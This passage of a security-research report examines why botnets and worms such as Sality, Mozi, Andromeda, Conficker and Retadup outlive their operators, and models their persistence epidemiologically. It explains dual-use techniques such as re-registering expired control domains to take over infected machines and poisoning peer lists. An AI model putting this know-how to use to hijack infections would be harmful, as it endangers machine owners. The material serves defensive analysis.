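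The same researchers warn that Mozi's authors could revive it, which would require the private key. Its devices still follow the old configuration files, two of which make them report to a web statistics service that appears to be offline. Someone who took over that service could count the devices, as 360 Netlab did in 2020 when it gained access to the authors' statistics, but could not send them commands without the key.

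### Andromeda's second life

Andromeda, also called Gamarue, was a program that criminals used to install other malware. It was linked to 80 malware families, according to Help Net Security's *Andromeda botnet dismantled in international cyber operation*. The same article reports that in the six months before the takedown, Microsoft detected or blocked Andromeda on more than a million machines a month. Avalanche's operators also used Andromeda, but the authorities left it out of their 2016 operation against Avalanche so that investigations could continue, as Shadowserver's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda* explains.

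Law enforcement agencies took Andromeda down on 29 November 2017. SC Media's *Global law enforcement operation decimates giant Andromeda botnet* reports that the agencies sinkholed about 1,500 domains and recorded roughly two million victim addresses. Police in Belarus arrested a man they described as the network's administrator.

As with Avalanche, the infections remained. In 2021 Andromeda turned up on refurbished laptops that a British government scheme had given to vulnerable children, according to Computer Weekly. It could still spread, because some versions copied themselves to USB drives.

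One such drive led to the takeover that the security company Mandiant described in January 2023. In December 2021 someone at a Ukrainian organisation plugged in a USB drive that carried several old strains of malware and double-clicked what looked like a folder. This installed a version of Andromeda that had been public since at least March 2013. The machine began contacting Andromeda's control domains, some of which had expired.

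On 19 January 2022 someone registered one of the expired domains. For months the machine reported to its new controllers and little else happened. On 6 September they sent it Kopiluwak, a program that collects basic information about a computer and its network. Two days later they installed a second program, Quietcanary, and used it to gather documents modified since the start of 2021. They mistyped one command and had to correct it, so a person was probably typing.

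Mandiant suspected the group was Turla, a Russian espionage group, partly because Turla had used Kopiluwak before. It found at least three re-registered Andromeda domains that it tied to the same group, though it never saw one of them in use. TechRadar's *Russia hacker group hijacks USB attacks by other criminals* says the domains connected to "hundreds" of infections. Mandiant saw the group install its own malware in only one case, and concluded that the group was choosing its victims carefully. There may have been other victims, because Mandiant could not see everything the group did and the servers were online for only a few days at a time.

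Computer Weekly, unlike Mandiant, says that Turla itself spread the infected USB drives in Ukraine. Mandiant's dates make this less likely, because the drive was in use before the January registration. If Mandiant's account is right, Turla only had to wait for computers already infected with Andromeda to contact it, and then pick the useful ones.

Old infections also helped the group hide. Defenders may well put off investigating an alert for criminal malware from 2013, and the malware on the drive would not point to Turla. John Hultquist of Mandiant called the method "piggybacking on other people's operations".

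### Lapsed domains behind other backdoors

Lapsed domains like Andromeda's were common. watchTowr Labs' *Backdooring Your Backdoors*, published in January 2025, describes a deliberate search for more. The researchers collected web shells, which are programs that intruders leave on hacked web servers to control the servers through a browser. They extracted the domain names from the code and bought more than 40 that nobody owned, for about $20 each.

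Many of the domains had belonged to web shell makers, who used them to secretly gain access to servers that other people had hacked. When an intruder installed a free web shell on a hacked server and opened it, hidden code made the intruder's browser fetch an image from the maker's domain, and that request revealed the shell's location. One shell also sent its password. Once the makers let the domains lapse, anyone who bought them could receive the same information.

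More than 4,000 backdoors contacted watchTowr's new domains, and over 3,900 of them used the same shell. The compromised systems included four government systems, including one belonging to the Federal High Court of Nigeria, and systems at several universities. The researchers logged the requests and returned an error page, but they said they could in theory have taken control of the systems.

Not all of these 4,000 were orphaned infections. In the most common type, the request came from the browser of whoever opened the shell, so someone was still visiting those pages. Some visitors may have been the site's own administrators, but others were probably the intruders. Where intruders were still visiting, the abandoned part was the maker's hidden channel. An intruder could fully control a server without knowing that a stranger had gained a way in for $20.

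Legitimate software has the same weakness. The Hacker News (2025) reports that watchTowr had earlier paid $20 for the old address of a server that supplied ownership records for domains ending in .mobi. More than 135,000 systems were still contacting it, including government and military mail servers.

### Whoever has the key, or whoever rents the address

Police arrested operators of both Mozi and Andromeda, but control of the two botnets passed on in different ways. If a botnet accepts only signed orders, whoever has the private key can revive it or shut it down, even after years have passed and every server has gone offline. If every copy of the key is lost, nobody can send an order the botnet will accept, and the infection lasts until owners clean or replace their machines.

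Whoever rents the address a botnet takes commands from controls it in practice. The Andromeda machines in Ukraine installed what the new owner of a domain sent them. Such domains are easy to find, because old malware samples are public and anyone can check whether the domains in them have expired, and registering one costs the same for a spy as for a defender.

Neither signed nor unsigned control is clearly better for the victims. Signing kept strangers from using Mozi's devices, but it also prevented defenders from sending a kill switch. Unsigned control lets defenders clean up cheaply, provided that they register the domain first and keep renewing it. If they let it lapse, someone else can register it and take control of the infected machines. To avoid repeating the previous owners' carelessness, watchTowr handed its domains to Shadowserver to run as sinkholes.

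A working botnet can also lose machines this way. EwDoor, which appeared in 2021, contained a list of up to 14 control servers, and most of the domain names on it were not yet registered. 360 Netlab registered the second name on the list. At first few machines contacted it, because most could reach the first server. On 8 November 2021 that server had a network fault for about three hours, and many machines switched to the researchers' domain. The makers of Pink, a botnet of more than 1.6 million devices, mostly in China, had guarded against this by making each device verify its controller.

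A botnet can also combine the two forms of control. In a later version of Mozi, a signed configuration file could name a control server, which could then direct attacks on websites without a new signed file for each one. If that server's commands were unsigned, a stranger who acquired its address could have directed the attacks. None of the five files that Mohammed and colleagues found in 2025 names such a server, so it appears that no one can take control this way for now.

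Outsiders without the key may still be able to break up a peer-to-peer botnet. Mohammed and colleagues suggest filling the devices' lists with false entries so the devices can no longer find one another. This would cut Mozi's devices off from new orders, including any future kill switch. It would not necessarily stop the worm from spreading, because each infected device finds victims by scanning the internet and gives them its own copy of Mozi.

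## Sality: a botnet that kept its operator until 2026

Sality, a Windows file infector first seen in 2003, still had an operator in 2026. It is easy to mistake for an abandoned infection because it was so old and kept infecting machines without anyone's help. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the security company and law enforcement agencies cut the operator off from more than 15,000 infected machines on 31 August 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, also says that an operator controlled the machines. Sality can therefore help show what an operator adds to an infection that spreads by itself.

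The operator had left plenty of traces. Infected machines passed one another signed lists of web addresses from which to download programs. *Sality* (Falliere, 2011) dates list number 147 to 14 April 2011, and *Sality 2003* (Kleissner, 2015) dates number 240 to 24 August 2015. That is a new list about every 17 days, each signed with the operator's private key. Falliere also traced the name "Sality" to Salavat City, a Russian town where the author may have lived. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that CrowdStrike places the operator in Bashkortostan, the region that includes Salavat. The original author may therefore have been involved throughout.

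### How a file infector renews itself

A program infected with Sality still runs normally, so the user has little reason to suspect anything. Falliere found that the virus searched every drive from B to Z and shared network folders for programs to infect. On USB drives, it left an infected copy of Windows Calculator or Minesweeper, along with a file containing instructions for Windows to run the copy when someone plugged the drive in.

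A single machine may have hundreds of infected programs, and opening any that the owner missed can restart the infection. If an office cleans all its computers but forgets a shared folder that contains an infected accounting program, the first person to open that program may reinfect their computer. That computer would then infect programs in every other folder it can reach. Restoring a program from a backup made during the infection can have the same effect years later.

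People also spread the virus when they copy or sell infected programs. Dragos' *The Trojan Horse Malware & Password “Cracking” Ecosystem Targeting Industrial Operators* describes a tool sold online to engineers who had lost the password to an industrial controller. The tool recovered the password and installed Sality on the engineer's computer. Dragos treated the seller as the attacker, which may be right, but a seller whose own computer was infected could also pass the virus on without knowing.

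### Worms that caught viruses

A file infector can also infect other malware, since a worm is usually another program on the disk. *Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012) reports that the antivirus company Bitdefender found 40,000 such combinations in a collection of 10 million files. In one, the virus Virtob had infected Rimecud, a worm that stole passwords and spread through USB drives, file-sharing programs and chat messages. Whenever that copy of Rimecud spread to a new machine, it carried Virtob with it. This combination could arise without anyone planning it, as long as both programs ended up on the same computer.

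Bitdefender also found Virtob in copies of Mydoom, which was already eight years old. Virtob contacts two control servers of its own, so a worm with no operator could deliver machines to the operator of the virus it carried. Botezatu suggested that carrying the virus might even help the worm. If antivirus software removed the virus but left the worm's file slightly altered, it might no longer recognise the worm. Bitdefender had not observed this happening.

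Botezatu expected the combinations to do much more damage than the creators of either part had intended. *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) objected that the company had no evidence that the combinations did more harm than the same two infections would separately. The 40,000 are also files rather than infected machines, so they show that accidental combinations were easy to find, but not that any spread widely.

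### New payloads, same old virus

Sality's operator could install almost any program on the infected machines but could not upgrade Sality itself. The virus spreads through code in infected programs on disks, USB drives and backups, and the operator could not replace all those copies. CrowdStrike explains that a new version would have competed with the old one for the same programs and split the botnet. Falliere found that two versions could not run on one machine at once, and that each major version had its own key and its own network.

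The operator released a new version at least once after the botnet had grown large, and the result supports CrowdStrike's explanation. Version 4 appeared around the end of 2010 and had a stronger key than version 3, which dates from 2009. On 24 September 2015, nearly five years later, Kleissner counted 69,193 addresses on the version 4 network and 251,459 on the version 3 network, so the newer version still had only about a fifth of the botnet. Both networks were still running in August 2026.

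### What the operator did with the botnet

Over the years the operator used Sality to install programs that sent spam, stole passwords and relayed traffic for other people. *Analysis of an Internet-wide Stealth Scan from a Botnet* (Dainotti and claffy, 2012) describes how the botnet spent 12 days in 2011 scanning the entire internet for telephone systems to break into. For the last eight years the main payload was EggJagger, which watches the clipboard for cryptocurrency wallet addresses. When a victim copies an address to make a payment, EggJagger replaces it with one of the operator's.

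CrowdStrike estimates that EggJagger stole at least 12.1 million rubles, or about $150,000, an average of less than $20,000 a year. If the operator had kept all the cryptocurrency, it would have been worth about 147 million rubles at its peak in January 2025. CrowdStrike thought this was enough to support one person with few costs. The estimate excludes any earnings from the other payloads.

The operator also used the botnet to flood three websites with traffic. The first, in April 2016, was an Arabic-language site about companies that trade in natural resources, and the motive is unclear. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the operator attacked a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv. The third target, in September 2023, was AvanChange, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange. The operator compiled the program for that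 attack seconds before uploading it, which led CrowdStrike to suspect a personal grievance, perhaps over a transaction.

Kleissner suspected that Sality was used in four more attacks, in 2014 and 2015, on the system he used to track botnets. The evidence for these is weaker. He noted that in each attack one of the computers sending traffic was known to have Sality, but that computer could also have had other malware, as some Conficker machines did.

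An orphaned infection could have kept running an old payload, but it could not have switched from spam to cryptocurrency or picked a new target the day after an invasion.

### What the size estimates measure

Published figures for Sality range from about 15,000 to 11 million, largely because they count different things. Europol, the European Union's police agency, gave two of the largest. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) quotes it as saying that the operator had access to up to one million machines at the botnet's peak, and that investigators had linked more than 11 million addresses to the botnet over its lifetime. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reported the second figure as 11 million infected devices. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*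 pointed out that neither Europol figure describes the botnet's size in 2026.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | about 3 million | addresses that took part in a 12-day scan | Dainotti and claffy |
| July 2014 | 507,692 | addresses on the peer-to-peer networks in a day | Kleissner |
| September 2015 | 320,652 | the same | Kleissner |
| 2015 | over 2 million | addresses in a day, including those that contacted sinkholed domains | Kleissner |
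| Peak, undated | up to 1 million | machines the operator could reach | Europol |
| Whole lifetime | over 11 million | addresses | Europol |
| August 2026 | over 15,000 | machines the operator could reach | CrowdStrike |

Kleissner's figure of two million was probably a peak. In his talk, he gives the daily count as both "more than 2 million" and "up to 2 million", and his breakdown by country implies about 1.34 million on 23 September 2015. Only about 20% of those addresses appeared on the peer-to-peer networks. The other 80% had contacted sinkholed domain names, some of which came from old download lists.

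Many of the machines behind that 80% may already have been out of the operator's reach. Versions of Sality from before 2008 had no peer-to-peer network and relied on a few download addresses written into the virus. Once defenders blocked those addresses, the operator could no longer send the machines anything. Part of Sality may have been orphaned long before 2026 while the operator still controlled the rest, which would help explain why Europol's peak is lower than Kleissner's daily count.

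Estimates from inside the network had a different problem, because they counted only the machines that others could contact directly. In an early attempt, Symantec joined the botnet with a fake peer and collected about 12,000 addresses of such machines in two days. It multiplied by ten to account for the rest, which gave a minimum of about 100,000. In July 2014 Kleissner found more than 500,000 addresses, of which only 1,080 belonged to directly reachable machines. Multiplying that count by ten would have given an estimate of only 10,800.

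### The decline under an operator

Kleissner's peer-to-peer count fell by 37% in the 14 months to September 2015. If the 320,652 addresses he found then were close to the number of machines, Sality shrank by an average of 24% a year to reach about 15,000 machines by August 2026. Conficker shrank by 23% a year in the countries where it declined slowly. The Sality rate is rough because it compares addresses with machines, but even if the 2015 count was a third too high or too low, the rate would change by less than three percentage points.

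The botnet shrank even though it had an operator. CrowdStrike says infections "regenerated continuously", but new infections must have replaced only some of the machines that owners cleaned or retired. Kleissner thought Sality survived mainly on pirated copies of Windows with updates turned off and on machines without antivirus software, since almost any antivirus product could remove it. Such machines probably became rarer, and the operator could not easily adapt the virus to newer ones.

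The operator could have used Sality to install a separate worm and gain machines that way. They may have tried and failed, or decided that a small botnet that needed little work was good enough. Sality might have shrunk faster without an operator. The similarity to Conficker makes it less likely that the operator had a large effect, but doesn't rule it out, because the two spread in different ways.

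### How defenders isolated the machines

In 2015 Kleissner thought nobody could control Sality's peer-to-peer networks without the private key. CrowdStrike set out to isolate the infected machines rather than command them, so it did not need the key. Sality checks the signature on an order, but it accepts as a peer any publicly reachable computer that replies in the right form.

Each infected machine keeps a list of up to 1,000 "super peers", which are infected machines that others can contact directly. It contacts them every 40 minutes and eventually drops any that don't answer. CrowdStrike exploited these checks to make machines discard the real super peers and list its sinkholes instead. It began with the super peers because they connected all the other machines. Most infected machines were behind firewalls or routers and could not be contacted from outside, so CrowdStrike waited for them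 to contact a sinkhole and then cleared their lists.

Law enforcement agencies also took down the web addresses on the latest download lists, so machines that still had those lists could not fetch anything new. The operator could not fix the weakness in the peer lists because it was in the code they had no good way to upgrade.

### An orphan since 31 August 2026

The operation orphaned the remaining infections but did not remove them. Malware that Sality had already installed stays active, according to CrowdStrike, so EggJagger presumably still swaps wallet addresses on some machines. If its code contains the operator's wallet addresses, the operator could keep receiving stolen money without being able to send commands.

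Sality may also still be spreading. Falliere found that it stopped infecting files when its peer list was empty, but CrowdStrike put sinkholes in the lists to trace infected machines, so those lists were not empty. Defenders may therefore have had to choose between stopping the spread and finding the victims, although no public test shows whether Sality still behaved this way in 2026.

The same rule could eventually weaken Sality's reservoirs. Every infected program carries a list of peers from when the virus infected it. If someone restores the program from a backup after all those peers have gone offline, the new infection should empty its list and stop infecting files. If some of the old super peers are still online, the new infection will probably be directed to a sinkhole.

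A stranger might be able to take over some of the machines. Kleissner reported in 2015 that Sality checked the signature on a download list but not on the programs at the listed addresses, so anyone who registered an expired domain on the list could make infected machines run a program. But CrowdStrike says that Sality's built-in keys verify the payloads, which would prevent this. If Kleissner's description still applies, someone has to keep attackers from getting the domains on the last lists for as long as machines have those lists.

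The operator is still free and presumably still has the private keys. The Record noted that it was unclear whether the operator would try to rebuild the botnet.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that infected machines that are online should now contact CrowdStrike's sinkholes, which lets the company identify them. Shadowserver is working with internet providers to notify the owners. Neither organisation appears to have published a count since the operation, and Shadowserver's *News & Insights* page, which has malware reports up to November 2026, has no report on Sality. If the number of infected machines falls by 24% a year, 15,000 would become about 11,400 by the end of August 2027. A count near that figure would suggest that the operator had done little to maintain the botnet's size, though the notifications could make the fall steeper.

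## What keeps a residual population alive

An infection can outlast its operators because some owners never clean their machines, because the malware still infects new ones, or because old copies return from storage. The table lists eleven cases. Its figures are variously counts of machines, internet addresses or blocked attacks, so they show roughly how far each infection has shrunk but can't be used to compare the infections' sizes.

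| Infection | Who left, and when | How it spreads | Where copies survive | Peak | Latest count | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Red | No operator from release (July 2001) | Scans for unpatched web servers | Memory only; machines with wrong clocks | 359,000 addresses | 275,000 addresses (August 2001) | Not documented |
| Slammer | No operator from release (January 2003) | Scans for unpatched database servers | Memory only | At least 75,000 machines | None detected (2023) | Probably the replacement of old servers |
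| Witty | No operator from release (March 2004) | Scans for one company's firewalls | Memory only | At most 12,000 machines | Half inactive after 12 hours | Mainly damage to its hosts |
| Mydoom | Unknown authors, date unknown | Email attachments | Old Windows XP machines | 16–25% of all email (2004) | Samples up to October 2025 | Apparently not over |
| Conficker | Operators stopped using it in 2009 | Network flaw, weak passwords, USB drives | USB drives, isolated networks | Over 6 million machines | Nearly 1 million machines (2014) | Still spreading in 2026 |
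| WannaCry | Authors all but abandoned it in May 2017 | Network flaw | Unpatched private networks | 200,000 to 2 million machines | About 5,130 Kaspersky users met it (Q2 2026) | Kill switch stopped most original copies; altered copies continue |
| PlugX USB worm | Operators gone by September 2023 | USB drives | USB drives, offline machines | 90,000–100,000 addresses a day | About 9,000 devices (undated) | Partial removal; not over |
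| Mozi | Police arrested the authors in 2021 | Weak passwords and flaws in routers | Devices that are always online | 160,000 devices a day (2020) | 12,501 devices a day (2025) | Kill switch in 2023; still spreading |
| Andromeda | Takedown in November 2017 | USB drives, in some versions | USB drives, old laptops | About 2 million addresses | Hundreds of infections behind hijacked domains (2022) | Not over |
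| Retadup | Police seized the servers in August 2019 | USB drives | USB drives | Hundreds of thousands of machines | Kaspersky blocked it on about 15,000 systems (2026) | Someone revived it around 2024 |
| Sality | Defenders cut off the operator in August 2026 | Infected programs, shared folders, USB drives | Programs, backups | Up to 1 million machines | Over 15,000 machines (August 2026) | Not over |

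Slammer and Witty, which clearly faded away, existed only in memory. The infections that were still active in the 2020s can all survive a restart on at least some machines. That probably helped them last, but Slammer and Witty also depended on particular products that owners have since replaced.

Most malware disappears much sooner than these famous cases. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* analysed 814 viruses that appeared in *Virus Bulletin*'s figures between February 1996 and March 2000. Many vanished within two months. After that, the number still circulating fell exponentially. It took about 14 months to fall to 37% of its starting level for viruses that infected documents or the part of a disk used at start-up, and six to nine months for those that infected program files. Antivirus software could usually detect a new virus within days or weeks, so even these ordinary viruses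 kept circulating long after a remedy was available. The true lifetimes were probably longer, because the sample included only viruses that both appeared and died out within those four years, which would have excluded anything as durable as Sality.

### A model of a steady infection

The simplest model in which an infection can persist treats all vulnerable machines as alike:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − δi

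Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that are infected, and di/dt is how fast that share changes. β (beta) is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect in a month if no others were infected. The factor 1 − i accounts for the machines it reaches that are already infected. δ (delta) is the cleanup rate, the share of infected machines that owners clean each month.

In the model, a cleaned machine can be reinfected immediately. This fits Slammer, because restarting a machine removed the worm but left the flaw unpatched. It fits a worm less well if its victims usually install the patch when they clean up.

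An infected machine stays infected for 1/δ months on average and infects up to β others in each of them, so the reproduction number at the start is β/δ. If β/δ is at most 1, the infection dies out. If it is higher, the infection grows until new infections and cleanups balance. At that point β(1 − i) = δ, which gives a steady share of

i* = 1 − δ/β

Suppose the infection rate β is 0.12 a month and the cleanup rate δ is 0.10. The reproduction number starts at 1.2, and the infected share settles at 1 − 0.10/0.12, or about 17% of the vulnerable pool. In a pool of a million machines, about 167,000 are then infected at any time, with 16,700 new infections and 16,700 cleanups every month. Each infection lasts ten months on average, but the infected population persists because new infections replace those that are cleaned up. Asghari and colleagues describe Conficker's long plateau in similar terms,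 as a balance between new infections and recovery.

A small change in the cleanup rate makes a large difference. If owners clean 11% of infected machines a month instead of 10%, the steady level halves to about 8%. At 12% the infection eventually dies out, but it takes 50 months to fall from 17% to 8% and another 100 to halve again. Someone who watched it for a year or two could easily conclude that it was permanent.

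### When the pool shrinks

The steady level also depends on a continuing supply of vulnerable machines. Suppose owners retire 2% of the whole pool every month, infected or not. If infected machines can still reach vulnerable ones as easily as before, the infected share stays at 17% while the pool shrinks. After five years, about 301,000 of the original million machines remain, and 50,000 of them are infected. After ten years, about 15,000 infected machines are left.

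The number of infected machines falls by 21% a year, even though every 100 infected machines still cause about ten new infections a month. This rate is close to Conficker's in the countries where it declined more slowly.

Infected machines can go on reaching vulnerable ones this easily if old machines leave in groups. For example, when one factory replaces all its computers, the networks in other factories are unaffected. But if a worm scans internet addresses at random, each scan becomes less likely to find a vulnerable machine as the pool shrinks, so β falls in proportion. In the example, β would drop to δ once the pool had shrunk by a sixth, which would take about nine months. The worm would then die out even though most of the vulnerable machines were still there.

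A worm that scans quickly can persist for longer. Slammer sent packets so fast that even a handful of vulnerable servers might have kept reinfecting one another if they ran for months between restarts.

### Highly connected machines

Machines also differ in how many others they can infect. A file server or a travelling contractor's laptop may come into contact with hundreds of machines, while an ordinary office computer exchanges files with only a few.

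According to the survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), Kephart and White modelled computer viruses in 1991 on a random network with one-way links, as when one person gives programs to another but receives none back. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) found that only a small fraction of known viruses had caused real incidents, partly because many had a reproduction number too low to persist. It suggested that the successful viruses spread slowly because people mostly exchanged software within local groups.

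Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani were puzzled that viruses could persist for so long while infecting so few computers. In the simple model, an infection can hold steady at 0.1% of machines only if β/δ is almost exactly 1.001. It is very unlikely that many different viruses would all have such finely balanced rates.

They proposed that viruses spread on scale-free networks, in which most machines have few links but a small number, called hubs, have very many. A hypothetical network of 10,000 randomly linked machines shows why hubs matter. In it, 9,900 machines have three links each and 100 hubs have 300 each. An infected machine has a 1% chance of infecting each machine it is linked to before its owner cleans it.

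In this model, the hubs keep the infection alive. An ordinary machine infects 0.03 others on average, while a hub infects three. About half of all links lead to a hub, so about 1.5 of those three are hubs themselves. Because each infected hub infects more than one other hub, the infection persists. The number of infected machines settles at about 87, of which 35 are hubs. If the same links were shared out evenly, each machine would have about six and would infect only 0.06 others, so the infection would die out.

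In the networks that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, the largest hubs become larger without limit as the network grows. They found that the threshold then disappears, so even a very weak infection can persist. For small values of λ (lambda), the rate of infection along a link divided by the cleanup rate, the infected share is roughly

2e^(−1/(mλ))

where m is the number of links a new machine makes when it joins the network. With m = 3, machines have six links on average. If λ is 0.05, about 0.25% of machines stay infected. If every machine had exactly six links, λ would need to be above about 0.17 for the infection to survive at all. The researchers' simulations, on networks of up to 8.5 million machines, also showed no threshold.

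In any real network, the largest hub has a finite number of links, so a threshold does exist, although it may be very low. A small infected population can also die out by chance. In the invented network, the infection would end if owners happened to clean most of the 35 infected hubs at about the same time. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the lifetime of an infection depends on the size of the network.

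The threshold also disappears only if hubs are common enough. In a scale-free network, the share of machines with k links is proportional to k^(−γ), where a larger γ (gamma, not the rate of decline for Conficker) means fewer hubs. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, found the usual threshold on networks where very large hubs are extremely rare. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* reports that scale-free networks behave like even networks only when γ is above 4. The survey adds that how hubs connect to one another can matter. Some early papers found that a threshold returned when a machine's number of links was related to its neighbours', but later work found that the threshold still vanished for γ between 2 and 3 unless the network had more complicated patterns.

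eWeek reported that two other researchers, Lloyd and May, had reached somewhat different conclusions. Lloyd raised a more practical objection, that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani had used a model in which machines could be infected repeatedly. If owners patch hubs when they clean them, the worm cannot reinfect them, and it loses the machines that sustained it.

A small pool of vulnerable computers could also explain the low infection levels, without hubs or a coincidence. The 17% in the earlier example is a share of that pool, not of all computers. If only one computer in 200 is vulnerable, a worm that holds steady at 17% of the pool infects less than 0.1% of all computers.

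Hubs probably matter little for Slammer and other worms that scan random addresses, because those worms do not follow links between machines. They may matter more for malware that spreads through shared folders and USB drives. The published counts of Conficker, Sality and the PlugX worm do not show which machine infected which, so researchers cannot use them to test this. If hubs do sustain an infection, defenders could end it with much less work. In the invented network, they would need to protect only the 100 hubs, or 1% of the machines.

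### Uneven cleanup

An infection can last for decades without spreading to new machines if some owners are much slower to clean their machines than others. For example, malware might stop spreading with a million machines still infected. On 95% of them, infections have a half-life of six months. The other 5% belong to owners who rarely check or replace their machines, and infections there have a half-life of five years.

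| Years | Quickly cleaned group | Slowly cleaned group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 237,500 | 43,500 | 281,000 |
| 2 | 59,400 | 37,900 | 97,300 |
| 5 | 930 | 25,000 | about 26,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 12,500 | 12,500 |

The total falls by 72% in the first year. If it kept falling at that rate, about three infected machines would be left after ten years, rather than 12,500. The decline slows because the machines that are easy to clean drop out first. After five years, nearly all the remaining machines are in the slow group, and the total falls by only 13% a year, even though no owner has become slower and the malware has not started to spread again.

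Early figures can therefore be a poor guide to how long an infection will last. A flattening curve is also weak evidence of new infections, because uneven cleanup alone can flatten it.

The Conficker record shows less of this effect than one might expect. Asghari and colleagues found that infections in each country fell at a nearly constant percentage rate, but the decline would have leveled off if owners had differed widely in how quickly they cleaned their machines. However, the decline began only about two years after the worm appeared, and many of the quickest owners may already have cleaned and patched their machines by then. The record also ends in 2014, possibly before the slowest owners accounted for most of the remaining infections.

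### Telling the causes apart

The total number of infected machines does not show whether a worm is sustaining itself by spreading between machines or is being reintroduced from other sources. Suppose the total stays at 1,000 on some group of networks. Each month, the owners clean 100 machines and the infected machines infect 60 others, so the worm's reproduction number is only 0.6. It would die out if it spread only between machines, but old USB drives and restored backups infect another 40 machines a month, which keeps the total level.

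To distinguish the causes, researchers need to track individual machines by an identifier that stays with the machine, such as the one Torpig sent, rather than by internet address. If most of the infected machines were never cleaned, the same machines should appear year after year, with few new ones.

If the malware is still spreading between machines, new victims should keep appearing, mostly on networks that already have infections. The number of new victims should rise and fall with the number of machines already infected, and cleaning one part of a network should protect neighbouring parts. The short lives of Mozi infections are good evidence of continued spread.

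Infections that come from a reservoir should keep appearing on a network after its owners have cleaned every machine. They should often appear after someone uses an old drive or restores a backup. The copy may also contain signs of its age. For example, a new Sality infection that tries to contact peers that disappeared years ago probably came from an old file.

The line between spread and a reservoir can be hard to draw. A USB drive that picks up the worm on Monday and is plugged into another computer on Tuesday is just a route of spread, but the same drive left in a drawer for six years is a reservoir. Both probably happen with the PlugX worm.

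Gen Digital's *Putting an end to Retadup* (2019) describes how the company's researchers worked with the French Gendarmerie to clean up the Retadup worm, which had infected hundreds of thousands of machines, mainly in Latin America. The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) reports that about two years earlier, someone began re-registering the worm's old control domains and using them to install other malware. Kaspersky has since blocked the worm on around 15,000 systems, mostly in Peru, Angola, Russia and Bolivia.

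Kaspersky's figure refers to attempts to infect protected systems, so copies of the worm must still be reaching new machines. Machines that missed the 2019 cleanup therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The copies could come from recently infected drives or from drives that have carried the worm since before the takedown, and the figure does not separate the two.

The cause also affects which remedy will work. Warning owners can help with machines that nobody has cleaned, but does little against a drive that will reinfect the machines next year.

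### The supply of old machines

Old malware was still reaching factory computers in 2026. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Kaspersky software blocked worms on 1.43% of the industrial computers it protected that quarter, and viruses on 1.29%. The report counts each computer once, no matter how many attempts the software blocked.

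Kaspersky ICS CERT says that a significant part of the worms and viruses now spreading consists of old versions whose control servers have shut down. Most of those it finds on removable drives are types that appeared around 2010 or modern programs that mine cryptocurrency. Worms and viruses also spread in backup archives, office documents, pirated games and cracked software.

The computers in these figures had antivirus software that stopped the malware. The infected machines are more likely to be unprotected computers nearby, and Kaspersky ICS CERT treats a high rate of blocked worms and viruses as a likely sign of such computers. If so, unprotected machines are very unevenly distributed. The share of industrial computers on which viruses were blocked ranged from 0.12% in Western Europe to 6.03% in Southeast Asia. In Africa, that share had risen for four quarters in a row to 4.22%, its highest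 since 2022, although the worldwide share of industrial computers facing malware of any kind was at its lowest since that year.

USB drives may be becoming a less important source of infection. Kaspersky's software blocked threats from removable drives on 0.24% of industrial computers, the lowest figure in its three-year series. But the software often cannot identify a threat's source, so the true share may be higher.

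Hospitals have a similar problem with equipment that is expensive to replace. Panda Security's *EternalBlue Exploit* cites medical devices as a common example of machines that run old versions of Windows and are difficult to update. It gives no count, and Panda sells security software, so this is much weaker evidence than the industrial figures.

StatCounter's measurements of website visits suggest that the oldest Windows systems are rare, but they are not reliable enough to show how fast those systems are disappearing. Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 is falling behind* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Windows 7 had 2.52% of Windows use and Windows XP had 0.22%. Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* (2026) puts Windows 7 at only 0.61% four months later. Owners are unlikely to have retired three-quarters of their Windows 7 machines in that time, so much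 of the fall is probably noise.

If a billion computers run Windows, even 0.61% of them would be about six million machines. That percentage also excludes machines that never visit a website, including many of the factory computers where Conficker survives.

A much larger group of machines is now losing support. Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025, but it still accounted for 26.27% of Windows use in February 2026. None of these machines can catch Conficker through the flaw it used in 2008, and some can receive security updates for longer. But once updates stop, any newly discovered flaw will stay open, and a future worm could persist on many machines. VPNCentral's *Over 511,000 outdated Microsoft IIS servers are still online* describes web servers that were also running old Microsoft software in March 2026, many with no further patches available.

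Fewer machines now appear to have the flaw that WannaCry used, at least on the open internet. Microsoft said the worm's attack code worked only against unpatched copies of Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 or earlier versions. In 2017, Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet for connected devices, found at least 91,081 vulnerable devices (*Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*). By July 2022, Shodan's count had fallen to 5,565, according to *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022). Some of these were decoys set up by researchers, though Kopriva thought they were well under half.

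A much higher figure from 2019 does not fit this decline. *Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (Dissent, 2019) quoted a report of up to 1.7 million vulnerable machines, while Shodan's data gave about a million. The number is unlikely to have risen tenfold in two years and then fallen by more than 99% in the next three. The 2019 figures probably included patched machines that still offered the old file-sharing service.

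There appears to be no published count for 2025 or 2026. The fall from 91,081 to 5,565 averages 43% a year, and at that rate about 600 vulnerable devices would remain by mid-2026. The real number could well be higher, because the owners who still hadn't patched after five years were probably the slowest to act. But decoys may make up a growing share of what such scans find, since researchers have a reason to keep them running.

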